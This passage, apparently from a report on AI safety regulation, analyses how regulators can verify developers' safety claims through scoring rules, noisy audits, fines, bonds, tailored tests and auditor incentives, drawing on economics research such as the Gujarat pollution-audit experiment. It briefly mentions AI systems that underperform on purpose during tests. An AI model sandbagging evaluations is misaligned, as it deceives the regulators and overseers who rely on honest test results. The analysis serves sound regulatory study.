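Claimants also lose little money by exaggerating slightly. If the highest reward is $10 million and the level is the refusal rate, exaggerating by two percentage points costs an average of $4,000. Under the steeper subsidy from the previous section, which runs from nothing at 80% to the maximum at 100%, the same lie exaggerates the level by 0.1 and costs an average of $100,000.

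For the same reason, a developer gains little from measuring its true level precisely. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) studies how to reward this kind of research when payments must stay within fixed limits. For a question with two possible answers, it finds a best rule that pays the same for every report above the initial estimate, and the same for every report below it. This rule gives the strongest reason to investigate but no reason to report exactly how far the estimate has moved.

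If the regulator tests every developer, it can base the payment on the score alone and needs no claims. Chakraborty and McAfee show how to correct such a payment for noise. If s(x) is the charge that the regulator would set for a true level x, it should charge approximately

s(x) − ½σ²s″(x)

for a measured level x, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s″ measures how sharply the charge curves. Suppose the charge is $1 million times the square of the failure rate in percentage points. A system that fails on 5% of requests should pay $25 million. With σ = 1.1 points, the average charge would be $26.2 million without the correction, which subtracts the extra $1.2 million. A straight-line charge needs no correction. But if the noise is spread continuously, no payment based on scores can exactly reproduce a reward that jumps at a true level of 95%.

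### Auditing only some of the claims

A scoring rule stops working if the regulator applies it only to the claims it audits. Suppose the regulator audits half of all claims, pays 2rs − r² for those, and pays the claimed level r for the rest. A developer whose true level is t then expects ½(2rt − r²) + ½r, which is highest when r is t + ½, so a developer at 0.4 would claim 0.9. Meir and colleagues prove that no pattern of audit rates fixes this design except auditing every claim.

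They instead choose the audit rate and the payments together, so that the average over audited and unaudited outcomes is itself a proper scoring rule. In their linear scheme, the regulator audits a claim r with probability r. It pays ¼ + r if it does not audit the claim, and 2s − ¾ if it does and the score is s. The developer's expected reward is

(1 − r)(¼ + r) + r(2t − ¾) = ¼ + 2rt − r².

The first product on the left equals ¼ + ¾r − r² and the second equals 2rt − ¾r, so their sum is ¼ + 2rt − r². Its slope in r is 2t − 2r, which is positive when r is below t and negative when r is above it, so the reward peaks at r = t. A developer with t = 0.6 expects a reward of 0.61 if it is honest and 0.52 if it claims 0.9.

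If a developer is audited, its payment depends only on its test score. A higher claim raises the payment the developer receives without an audit, but it also makes an audit more likely, and audited developers usually receive less. The regulator never compares the claim with the score, so it never has to accuse anyone of lying. Developers also cannot gain by failing the test on purpose, because a higher score always earns a higher payment.

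An honest developer can still lose money. If the developer at 0.6 gets an unlucky score of 0.3, it must pay 0.15, and a score of 0 would cost it 0.75, the largest possible loss. Even a score of exactly 0.6 earns it only 0.45, compared with 0.85 without an audit. Its average payment is 0.61, so it is slightly overpaid in expectation despite the risk of a loss.

In the linear scheme, the regulator overpays a developer whose true level is t by (t − ½)², which is zero at 0.5 and rises to 0.25 at either end of the scale. If true levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the regulator audits half of all claims and overpays by 0.083 on average. With perfect audits, the monotone-cutoff scheme could match that overpayment under the same limit on losses while auditing only 11% of claims.

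### Audits, overpayment and the largest fine

Meir and colleagues generalise the linear scheme to a polynomial one with two settings, a whole number κ and a fraction θ. The regulator audits a claim r with probability θr^(1/κ), and an honest developer expects

k + t^(1 + 1/κ), where k = κ^κ/(κ + 1)^(κ + 1).

Setting both κ and θ to 1 gives the linear scheme. As κ grows, the bonus k shrinks towards zero and the second term approaches t, so overpayment disappears. But the audit rate also rises, because r^(1/κ) approaches 1 for every claim above zero.

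The regulator can reduce audits by lowering θ, which does not affect overpayment at all. The cost appears in the payment after an audit, which is

k + (1 + 1/κ)s/θ − 1/(κθ^(κ + 1)).

The last term grows quickly as θ falls, so rarer audits require larger penalties for low scores. The regulator must trade off audits, overpayment and the maximum fine. The table gives results for evenly spread true levels, using the lowest θ that each limit on losses allows. A loss of 1 equals the full reward due for a perfect system.

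| κ | Average overpayment | Audits if the largest loss is 0.75 | If it is 2 | If it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 50% | 33% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.048 | 55% | 41% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.022 | 66% | 56% | 50% |

The regulator does much worse when audits are noisy. With perfect audits and a fine of 4, it could avoid overpayment by auditing 11% of claims. Meir and colleagues find that, on the distribution of SAT scores, the monotone-cutoff scheme with no fine does better than the polynomial scheme with a high fine. They do not claim that the polynomial scheme is the best for noisy audits, so a better one may exist.

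The larger fines would also be difficult to defend in court. Under the scheme in the last column with κ = 1, the regulator audits an honest developer at 0.6 with probability 29%. If the developer scores exactly 0.6, the test has confirmed its claim, but it must still pay 1.53, or more than $15 million if the full reward is $10 million. It is in effect punished for being audited. Its average reward is still 0.61 because it receives 1.49 if there is no audit.

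Under limited liability, the regulator cannot impose fines, so the polynomial scheme is unavailable. Meir and colleagues conjecture that the regulator can then do no better than mix "audit all", which tests everyone and pays roughly the score, with "pay all", which tests nobody and pays everyone the full reward. A mixture that audits 75% of claimants and gives the rest the full reward overpays by 0.125 on average when true levels are evenly spread. With perfect audits, the monotone-cutoff scheme needed to audit only 15% for the same result. If the conjecture is right, claims are almost useless to a regulator with a noisy test and no fines, because choosing whom to audit at random works just as well. The conjecture is unproven, and it concerns rewards that should match each claimant's level. A later section discusses other kinds of award that need no fines.

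### Using the whole set of claims

Meir and colleagues also describe a scheme that needs no fines and, when everyone is honest, no audits. The regulator must know exactly how many claimants are at each level, though it does not know which ones. It counts the claims and looks for the highest level with too many. It then audits everyone who claimed that level and pays them by a scoring rule that is very close to paying the score. Everyone else receives the level they claimed plus a small bonus.

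Suppose the regulator knows that two developers are at 0.8, three at 0.6 and five at 0.4. If one of those at 0.6 claims 0.8, three developers claim 0.8 when only two should, so the regulator audits all three. The liar receives about 0.6 on average and would have done better to tell the truth. The two honest developers still receive at least 0.8 on average despite the audit. Meir and colleagues prove that the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to be honest. This is a weaker guarantee than the linear scheme's, because honesty may not be a developer's best choice if others lie.

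The scheme depends on the regulator knowing exactly how many developers are at each level. Suppose two developers are at 0.8, three at 0.6 and five at 0.4, but the regulator believes the counts are three, three and four. One developer at 0.6 can then claim 0.8, and one at 0.4 can claim 0.6. The claims match the regulator's counts, so it audits nobody and rewards two false claims. If everyone is honest, the regulator sees five claims at 0.4 when it expects four, and audits five honest developers.

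Meir and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator is unlikely to have such a count, and they call the scheme a "toy mechanism". Old data would not be enough, because the reward changes the numbers at each level. The proof also requires a few clearly separated levels, and refusal rates do not fall into such levels.

### Claimants who dislike risk

All the schemes above assume that developers care only about their average reward. Liu and Saona show how a proper scoring rule can fail without this assumption. An analyst reports the probability r that a project will succeed and receives 100[1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it receives 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 brings 75 in either case, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5 instead.

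The linear scheme has a similar weakness, but it distorts claims downwards. Suppose a developer at 0.6 always scores exactly 0.6, for simplicity, and values a 50% chance of winning 1 at only 0.38. With exponential utility, the model of risk aversion that Liu and Saona use, it would claim 0.56, because a lower claim makes an audit less likely. A slight understatement does little harm in a safety scheme, but large penalties can make even a truthful scheme uninformative. In the version with a largest loss of 4, the same developer would claim 0, which guarantees it a payment of 0.25 without an audit.

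Risk aversion also makes false alarms more damaging than missed lies. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this with Italian students, who could each steal €10 from another participant and faced a €10 fine. In one version, half of the thieves escaped the fine, and 75.0% of students stole. In another, every thief paid but half of the honest students were also fined by mistake, and 91.7% stole. In both versions, stealing left a student €5 better off on average than not stealing. But an honest student with €10 who was fined by mistake ended with nothing, while a fined thief still had the stolen money.

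The difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted the students' starting money to make up for this, which suggests that risk aversion, rather than a particular resentment of wrongful punishment, caused the difference. The experiment is only a rough guide to how developers would behave. Its error rates were extreme, and because the students could not leave the game, it did not measure how many honest claimants would stay away.

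If the regulator knows how much a developer dislikes risk, it can adjust the payments to make honesty the developer's best choice again. Liu and Saona derive the adjustment for exponential utility. But a regulator is unlikely to know this about each developer, and they show that very few payment rules work for every degree of risk aversion. When a question has two possible answers, the regulator can learn little more from such rules than which answer the developer thinks is more likely.

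Earlier research offers another solution, which is to pay developers in chances of winning a fixed prize. A developer entitled to 61% of a $10 million reward would instead receive a 61% chance of the whole amount. Since there are only two outcomes, every developer prefers a higher chance of winning, however much it dislikes risk. But a chance cannot be negative, so the regulator would have to rescale the linear scheme's payments to lie between 0 and 1. The developer of a system that refused no dangerous requests would then have a 50% chance of winning the prize.

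The simplest response is often to use smaller fines, even though they require more audits. Polinsky and Shavell explain that the best fine may be well below the maximum if people dislike risk, and that the possibility of mistakes generally lowers it further.

### Bonds and delayed payment

Raising a fine above what a developer can pay has no further effect. The American Economic Association calls this the "judgment-proof problem", in which a company takes excessive risks because bankruptcy would let it escape the damages. One remedy is a bond, which the developer deposits in advance and forfeits if it fails an audit, so the regulator knows it can collect the money.

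Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a related requirement for oil and gas companies in Texas. A 2001 law made them buy insurance against damages that exceeded their own assets, and insurers charged riskier companies more. Small companies' environmental records improved substantially. Their production fell, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. This is good evidence that making companies financially responsible can change both how they behave and which of them stay in the market. It is weaker evidence for bonds tied to safety tests, because an insurer pays for actual damage, whereas a developer could forfeit a bond after one unlucky score.

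A bond therefore makes it possible to collect a fine but does not reduce false alarms. It also costs honest developers money, even if they never forfeit it. If tying up money costs a developer 8% a year, a $50 million bond costs it $4 million annually, more than three times its expected loss from false alarms under the better test in the first table. A small company may not be able to raise the money, however safe its system is.

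The regulator could instead delay part of the reward and cancel it if later evidence is bad. The developer never has to pay anything back, so this works even under limited liability, although the regulator can take away only what it has withheld. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyses the best time to pay someone whose actions have consequences that appear gradually. Waiting gives the payer more information, but the recipient would rather have the money sooner and must receive more to make up for the delay. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) applies the same trade-off to proposals to make banks delay or reclaim bonuses. Bringing in business shows results immediately, whereas careless checking of that business may take years to show, and a safety claim is more like the checking.

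More evidence can greatly reduce an honest claimant's expected loss. Suppose the regulator had been using one test with β = 0.6 and α = 0.4, but now runs nine independent tests of the same quality over two years and penalises a developer only if it fails at least five. The detection rate rises to 73% and the false-alarm rate falls to 27%. With the same 25% audit rate and $10 million gain from lying, the penalty needed to deter lying falls from $200 million to $86 million, and an honest developer's expected loss falls from $20 million to $5.7 million.

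If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, the regulator must promise $12.1 million in two years to match $10 million today. The benefit also depends on the tests' errors being independent, which they would not be if all nine tests used the same faulty judge. The developer must also leave the system unchanged in the meantime, or the later tests will measure a different system from the one in its original claim.

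## Choosing the test and how much its result should decide

So far, the regulator has given every developer the same test. But developers make different claims, and a test that exposes one kind of lie may miss another. A system could do well on 400 ordinary dangerous requests even if it would fail under a month of attacks by weapons experts. The regulator can therefore match the test to the claim. It must also decide how much should depend on the result, especially when it cannot fine a developer that lies.

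### Which lies can succeed

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied when the revelation principle still holds under partial verification, where a claimant's true level determines which lies always succeed and which are impossible. According to this principle, whatever a verifier can achieve with any set of rules, it can also achieve with rules that make honesty the claimant's best choice. The principle holds if, whenever A can pass as B and B can pass as C, A can also pass as C.

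*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) adapts an example from Green and Laffont in which the chain breaks. The version below uses three AI systems, each weak in one area.

| System | Weapons test | Hacking test | Fraud test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | passes | fails |
| B | fails | passes | passes |
| C | passes | fails | passes |

Suppose the regulator gives the weapons test to developers that claim to have system A, the hacking test to those that claim B, and the fraud test to those that claim C. A can then pass as B, and B can pass as C, but A cannot pass as C. To approve A and B but not C, the regulator must approve only systems that pass the hacking test. To approve B and C but not A, it must use the fraud test, even for a developer that truthfully claims B.

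Whether A can pass as B therefore depends on the test. A can pass if the regulator gives developers that claim B the hacking test, but not if it gives them the fraud test. Earlier researchers, including Ferraioli and Ventre, took the chance of passing as someone else as given. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that this chance depends on the test, and that the right test depends on which systems the regulator wants to reward.

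Choosing the test at random can also help. Suppose A deserves $10 million, while B and C deserve $6 million each. C could claim to be A and pass the weapons test, and B could do the same with the hacking test. The regulator could give both tests, but it is cheaper to toss a coin and give one. A passes either way. If B or C claimed to be A, it would have an even chance of getting $10 million, which is worth $5 million on average, so each does better to be honest and take $6 million.

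### The most discerning test

In Ball and Kattwinkel's general model, the developer makes a claim and the regulator picks a pass–fail test. The developer sees the test and privately decides whether to try to pass or to fail on purpose, which it can do at no cost. If it tries, its chance of passing depends on its system and on the test. The regulator cannot tell a deliberate failure from a real one, so it can reserve a reward for developers that pass but not for those that fail despite trying. If it offered free engineering help to every developer that failed, developers with safe systems could fail deliberately to get it. A later section covers AI systems that underperform on purpose.

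A test is most discerning for a claim if, of all the available tests, it gives developers that truly fit the claim the largest advantage relative to every other kind of developer. Suppose a "specialist" has trained its system to resist weapons experts, while a "generalist" has trained its system to refuse ordinary dangerous requests. Their chances of passing two tests are as follows.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
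|---|---|---|
| Expert weapons test | 60% | 10% |
| General 400-request test | 70% | 95% |

The general test is useless for confirming a specialist's claim, because generalists pass it even more often than specialists do. It may still look fairer to honest specialists, who are more likely to pass it than the expert test. But the regulator can give them the same chance of success by using the expert test and also accepting a random quarter of the developers that fail it. An honest specialist then succeeds 60% + ¼ × 40% = 70% of the time, as on the general test. A generalist that poses as a specialist succeeds 32.5% of the time, down from 95%.

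The formal definition uses the same kind of conversion. One test is more discerning than another for a claim if the regulator can accept a share k₁ of its passes and a share k₀ of its failures so that honest claimants do exactly as well as on the other test and nobody else does better. In the example, k₁ is 1 and k₀ is ¼. The definition requires k₀ to be no larger than k₁, because otherwise developers would fail on purpose. The same calculation shows that the general test is the most discerning for the generalist's claim.

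Theorem 1 in the paper proves that a regulator can always replace a test with a more discerning one and still achieve every outcome it could before. The regulator does not have to accept any failures after the switch. The conversion only proves that it loses nothing, and it may then find a better rule. If every claim has a most discerning test, Theorem 2 shows that the regulator can match each claim to that test once and keep the match, whatever it later decides to reward. Any other match would rule out some goal that the regulator could otherwise reach with its tests. System B in the first table has no most discerning test, which is why B's test had to change when the regulator's goal changed.

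Ball and Kattwinkel also give a simple check for a set of tests that honest claimants always pass. Suppose a developer at 93% passes the test for 94% half the time, and a developer at 94% passes the test for 95% half the time. The tests are most discerning only if the developer at 93% passes the test for 95% at least a quarter of the time. If that developer passed it only 20% of the time, a developer at 94% would be two and a half times as likely to pass it, but only twice as likely to pass the test for 94%. The harder test would then separate the two developers better, so the regulator might want to use it for both claims. When every pass rate is either 0% or 100%, this check becomes Green and Laffont's chain condition.

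To apply any of this, a regulator needs to know how often impostors pass and how often honest developers do. It could estimate both rates by running the tests on systems whose weaknesses it already knows.

### How the best scheme changes as checks improve

Ball and Kattwinkel mainly apply their analysis to a seller that checks what buyers claim about themselves, but they note that it also fits a purchaser that checks a supplier's costs. Suppose a regulator pays developers to install a safeguard worth $10 million to the public. The developers' costs are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, and each developer would like to overstate its own. Honest claims always pass the check, and larger exaggerations are easier to catch. A developer that fails the check gets nothing.

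Without a check, the best the regulator can do is offer everyone $5 million, which half of the developers accept. With a check that misses a $1 million exaggeration 37% of the time, it can pay most developers about $1 million more than their stated cost and include those with costs up to about $9 million. A developer whose true cost is $2 million would then make $1 million by being honest. If it claimed $3 million, it would have a 37% chance of making $2 million, an average of $0.74 million. With a perfect check, the regulator pays each developer exactly its cost and all of them install the safeguard. The scheme changes smoothly between these extremes, with payments following costs more closely and more developers taking part as the check improves.

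The change is gradual only because the worst outcome for a developer that fails is to receive nothing. If the regulator could impose unlimited punishments and honest developers never failed the check, even a weak check would work almost as well as a perfect one. The assumption that honest developers never fail may be reasonable for a check of invoices, but not for a test of refusal rates, where false alarms are common.

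In the auction version of the model, the best rule favours bidders whose claims are easier to check, which gives developers a reason to open their systems to inspection. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' contest, by contrast, being expensive to audit could be an advantage.

### When the regulator can only take back the award

Many agencies cannot fine a firm for a false claim, but they can cancel its award or exclude it from future ones. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk cite a supplier of food baskets for Syria that made about $106,000 by tampering with the contents of more than 55,000 baskets. The supplier was barred from further work for the US aid agency. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's shortlisting rule, described earlier, addresses this kind of limit.

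Suppose the regulator awards a contract, checks the winner afterwards and can take back a share c of the contract's value if the claim was false. A liar that makes the highest claim keeps 1 − c of whatever it wins. Honesty is then the better choice only if

weakest claimant's chance of winning ≥ (1 − c) × strongest claimant's chance of winning.

If c is 40%, the weakest claimant must win at least 60% as often as the strongest. A regulator that always gave the contract to the highest claim would break this condition. Everyone would then make the highest possible claim, and the regulator would in effect be choosing at random. The share c can also account for checks that miss some lies. If the regulator can recover 80% of the value but detects only half of all lies, c is again 40%.

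This condition leaves the regulator little room to favour good developers. Suppose there are many developers, and their values to the public are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the best rule, the winner's average value works out at

(1 − √(1 − c))/c.

With c at 40%, this is 0.56, hardly better than the 0.50 the regulator would get by drawing a name at random. With c at 90%, it is 0.76. Beyond a certain number, additional applicants make no difference. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk suggest that a grant agency could apply such a rule by sorting applicants into a few broad categories, setting aside money for each, and drawing winners at random within them.

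Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, find a similar limit when several parties with private evidence try to influence one decision, such as whether Sweden should subsidise a new drug. If checks are perfect, the best scheme resembles a vote. Each party either votes for or against, which carries a standard weight, or makes a specific claim about its evidence, which can carry more weight. The decision-maker checks a claim only if it changes the outcome.

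In the version of the model with imperfect checks, a check exposes a lie with probability p and otherwise seems to confirm it. Even if the decision-maker checks every claim, a liar gets away with probability 1 − p. A party with the strongest evidence can therefore get its preferred decision at most 1/(1 − p) times as often as a party on the same side with the weakest evidence. If p is 60%, the limit is 2.5 times. To stay within this limit, the decision-maker may have to give every claim above a certain strength the same weight. The decision-maker also groups the weakest claims together, because giving them a better chance makes lying less tempting and so needs fewer checks.

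If supporters and opponents are evenly balanced, a check that catches more than half of all lies needs no cap at the top. Even a party with weak evidence then gets its way at least half the time, so lying can at most double how often it does.

Imperfect checks also change which claims need checking. If the decision-maker still checks only the claims that change the outcome, a party can gain by exaggerating and has nothing to lose, because it gets the decision it wants if the check misses the lie and the decision honesty would have brought if it is caught. The decision-maker must therefore sometimes check claims that did not change the outcome and decide against any party it catches lying, so that lying can cause a party to lose a decision it would otherwise have won.

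### Letting claimants choose how their scores count

A regulator that cannot punish liars may still learn something from the risks that developers are willing to take. Pereyra and Silva (2023), in *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification*, consider a planner who hands out awards of two qualities and has a free but imperfect score for each claimant. Their main example, restated for government contracts, has enough large contracts for half of the developers and enough small ones for everyone. Every developer values a large contract twice as much as a small one. Half of the developers are strong, and the public gains 4 from giving one of them a large contract and 2 from giving it a small one. For weak developers, the gains are 2 and 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, and strong developers tend to score higher.

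If the government relies on scores alone, it gives large contracts to developers that score above 0.5, and the average public gain is 2.375. The best scheme has two tracks, and each developer chooses one before taking the test.

| | Cautious track | Ambitious track |
|---|---|---|
| Large contract | score of 0.64 or more | score of 0.36 or more |
| Small contract | any lower score | score from 0.15 to 0.36 |
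| No contract | never | score below 0.15 |

Strong developers expect to score well, so they choose the ambitious track, and weak ones choose the cautious track. Strong developers then win large contracts 87% of the time, up from 75% under scores alone. The average public gain rises to 2.415, which closes about a third of the gap to the 2.5 the government would achieve if it knew which developers were strong.

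The scheme is inefficient after the fact, because about 2% of strong developers get nothing even though small contracts are left over and the public would gain from giving them one. But if developers expected the government to hand out the leftover contracts anyway, weak ones would choose the ambitious track too. Pereyra and Silva prove that, under a mild condition on the scores, every optimal scheme leaves some of the lesser awards unused if there are enough of them. In the example, a government that cannot commit to leaving contracts unused must go back to using scores alone. The scheme also depends on the model's assumption that every contract benefits the public, which may not be true if the weak developers' systems are dangerous.

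If all the contracts are the same size, the best scheme ignores claims and gives the contracts to the developers with the highest scores. This resembles Meir and colleagues' conjecture that claims are almost useless when tests are noisy and there are no fines. The choice of track is informative only because the government can offer a smaller award as well as a larger one.

### Claimants who are unsure of their own quality

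The schemes above use tests to check what developers already know. A test can also reveal something they don't know, particularly when a claim concerns failures too rare for them to have measured. Khalfan (2023), in *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection*, studies a claimant that has only a rough idea of its quality and a verifier that can pay to learn the true quality. The inspection is accurate, and the noise is in what the claimant knows.

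Suppose a system can turn out to be good, marginal or unsafe. An inspection costs the regulator $2 million, and a fifth of developers are hopeful about their systems.

| | Good (public gains $10 million) | Marginal (public gains $1 million) | Unsafe (public loses $4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful developer | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Doubtful developer | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If the regulator knew which developers were hopeful, it would approve all of them without inspection and reject the rest. But if it relied on developers' own claims, doubtful developers would claim to be hopeful. The best scheme inspects every developer that claims to be hopeful and approves only the good systems. It approves 10% of the others at random, without inspection. A doubtful developer would also have a 10% chance of passing an inspection, so it has no reason to lie. This scheme gains an average of $0.71 million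 per applicant, compared with $0.30 million from either approving everyone or inspecting everyone and rejecting only the unsafe systems.

Khalfan identifies four kinds of loss in schemes like this, and three of them appear in the example. The regulator approves some doubtful developers, spends money on inspecting hopeful ones that it would rather have approved outright, and rejects marginal systems that would have benefited the public. The fourth, inspecting some developers that it would rather have rejected outright, can occur when there are more than two levels of confidence. The regulator rejects marginal systems deliberately, because if it approved them, a doubtful developer would have a 40% chance of passing an inspection, and the regulator would have to approve 40% of doubtful developers to keep them honest. A regulator that cannot commit to rejecting marginal systems therefore gains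 only $0.51 million per applicant.

Treating all developers alike is sometimes better. If half of them were hopeful, the regulator would gain $2.40 million per applicant by approving everyone and $1.95 million by separating the hopeful from the doubtful. Random approval also makes little sense when an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. The regulator could instead offer doubtful developers something harmless of similar value, such as a small research grant, but this might attract applicants with no serious product.

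### What a better test is worth

A tailored test usually costs more than a general one, and how much it is worth depends on what the regulator can do with the result. In the contract example with many developers, suppose a value of 1 stands for $10 million, the general test catches half of all lies, and a tailored one catches 90%. If the regulator can recover 80% of the contract's value from a liar, the tailored test raises c from 40% to 72% and the winner's average value from 0.56 to 0.65. Because the regulator tests only the winner, it could pay about $0.9 million more for the tailored test. If it can recover only 20%, the tailored test is worth only about $0.1 million more than the general one. Stronger powers to cancel contracts would then be a better investment, provided honest winners rarely fail the test.

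Tailoring the test matters most when developers are safe in different ways, like the specialist and the generalist. If developers differ only in how often they refuse the same kinds of requests, any sensible test will tend to rank them in the same order, and the regulator may gain more from a longer test than from a different one.

Broad grades require no extra testing, and they suit a regulator whose checks are weak or whose penalties are small, because it could not get developers to report honestly under finer grades. Their main drawback is that a developer gains nothing from an improvement that does not raise its grade. The allocation models above omit this drawback because they treat each developer's quality as fixed. A regulator that only wants to choose among existing systems can therefore accept broader grades than one that wants developers to make their systems safer.

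## Choosing and paying the auditors

The calculations so far assume that whoever runs the test reports the result honestly. But in many industries, the claimant chooses the auditor and pays its fee. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $50,000 a year from testing a developer's systems and expects to keep the work for five years. If it reports a fail, it may lose $250,000 of future profit to a more lenient competitor. It may also lose other clients, because developers that expect a poor score look for an auditor with a reputation for leniency. The auditor loses nothing by reporting a false pass unless someone finds out.

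Noise makes it hard to tell whether an auditor has inflated a score. Suppose a system truly refuses 93% of dangerous requests and the auditor reports 95%, exactly the pass mark. An honest 400-request test would give a score at least that high about 7% of the time, so the auditor can say that the developer was lucky. One retest does not settle this. If the regulator runs 400 requests of its own and gets 93%, the auditor's score is two points higher, but a gap at least that large in the developer's favour would occur about 15% of the time even if both tests were honest. If an auditor's scores exceed the retests by an average of two points over 25 such systems, however, luck is no longer a believable excuse, because the chance of such a gap from honest testing is less than one in ten million.

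An auditor can still avoid detection by cheating rarely. If it adds two points to only one report in ten, its average rises by 0.2 points, and the regulator would need several hundred retests to notice. Few AI auditors will ever test that many systems. The regulator can learn more from each check by demanding the auditor's records and grading the same 400 answers again. The choice of requests then adds no noise to the comparison, so any difference must come from the grading or from invented data. Regrading would not catch an auditor that chose easy requests or discarded a bad run.

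### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from pollution control in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to change how factories get their auditors. Since 1996, the state had required the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid themselves. Auditors had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater.

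Under the old rules, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose plants at random within each region, placing 233 under new rules and leaving 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

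1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

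The accuracy formula suited noisy measurements because it averaged the differences between audit and back-check readings over nine pollutants. Random errors partly cancelled out, leaving consistent under-reporting visible in the average.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let them compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The first three rows below cover all pollutants. The last two give the share of readings for soot and dust from boilers that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

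| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
| Soot readings just inside the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot readings just inside the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new rules cut this by about 80%. The cluster of soot readings just inside the limit did not by itself prove lying, because plants might have aimed for that range to save money, as the bidders described earlier aim just above a pass mark. The back-checks ruled this out by finding that actual soot levels were widely spread and 59% exceeded the limit. The new rules shrank the cluster but did not remove it.

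Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when working under the new rules, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

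Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than 50% received a closure warning or lost their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit. Honest audits mattered only where bad results had serious consequences. An AI regulator that punished only extreme failures should expect better auditing to improve mainly the worst systems.

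### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. There is some weaker evidence on accuracy pay. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old rules, when this pay began. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed between the two years may explain the rise.

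Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Auditors could pocket a higher fee without measuring properly if nobody checked their work. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to please the plants that might rehire them, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. A regulator that adopts only the central fund therefore cannot count on an 80% fall in false reports.

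The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants might learn to bribe the back-checkers. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Paying for honest checks without knowing the answer

In Gujarat, trusted colleges could repeat a measurement. A regulator that has no trusted institution to do this, or can't afford to repeat enough of the work, has to pay auditors for honest effort without knowing the right answer.

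*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) studies this problem for blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central authority. Like a regulator that cannot commit to its audits, the checkers are tempted to save effort by approving everything unread when nobody cheats. The paper proves that no payment rule can keep everyone honest all the time if checking takes effort, honest work always passes and checkers report only pass or fail.

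One remedy is to plant errors for auditors to find. Suppose it costs an auditor $2,000 to check a batch of a model's answers for dangerous ones. The regulator plants a dangerous answer in one batch out of eight and pays a bonus to an auditor that identifies it. If careful reading finds 90% of planted answers, the bonus must be at least $17,800 to cover the cost of reading, because the auditor earns it in only 11% of batches.

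Planted errors are better at catching lazy auditors than bribed ones. A developer that knows what its own system wrote could tell a bribed auditor to ignore the system's dangerous answers and report only the planted ones. Planting a bad answer in a batch is also much easier than disguising a whole unsafe system as a normal client.

Another remedy is peer prediction, which pays each auditor according to how its verdict compares with that of another auditor that did the same work. Rewarding all agreement equally would fail, because both auditors could answer "sound" every time, so the payment must be larger when they agree on the rarer verdict.

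For example, suppose one batch in eight is flawed, and an auditor that reads a batch reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. Honest auditors then call 20% of batches flawed and 80% sound. The regulator pays each of two auditors $50,000 if both say "flawed", $12,500 if both say "sound" and nothing if they disagree. It charges each $10,000 to take part. When an auditor finds a flaw, there is a 55% chance that an honest colleague found one too. Reporting the flaw therefore earns the auditor $27,500 on average before the charge, compared with about $5,600 for hiding it.

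The table gives an auditor's average payment after the charge, but before the $2,000 cost of reading, when the other auditor is honest.

| | One batch in eight is flawed | No batch is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the batch and reports honestly | $4,375 | $625 |
| Says "sound" without reading | $0 | $1,250 |

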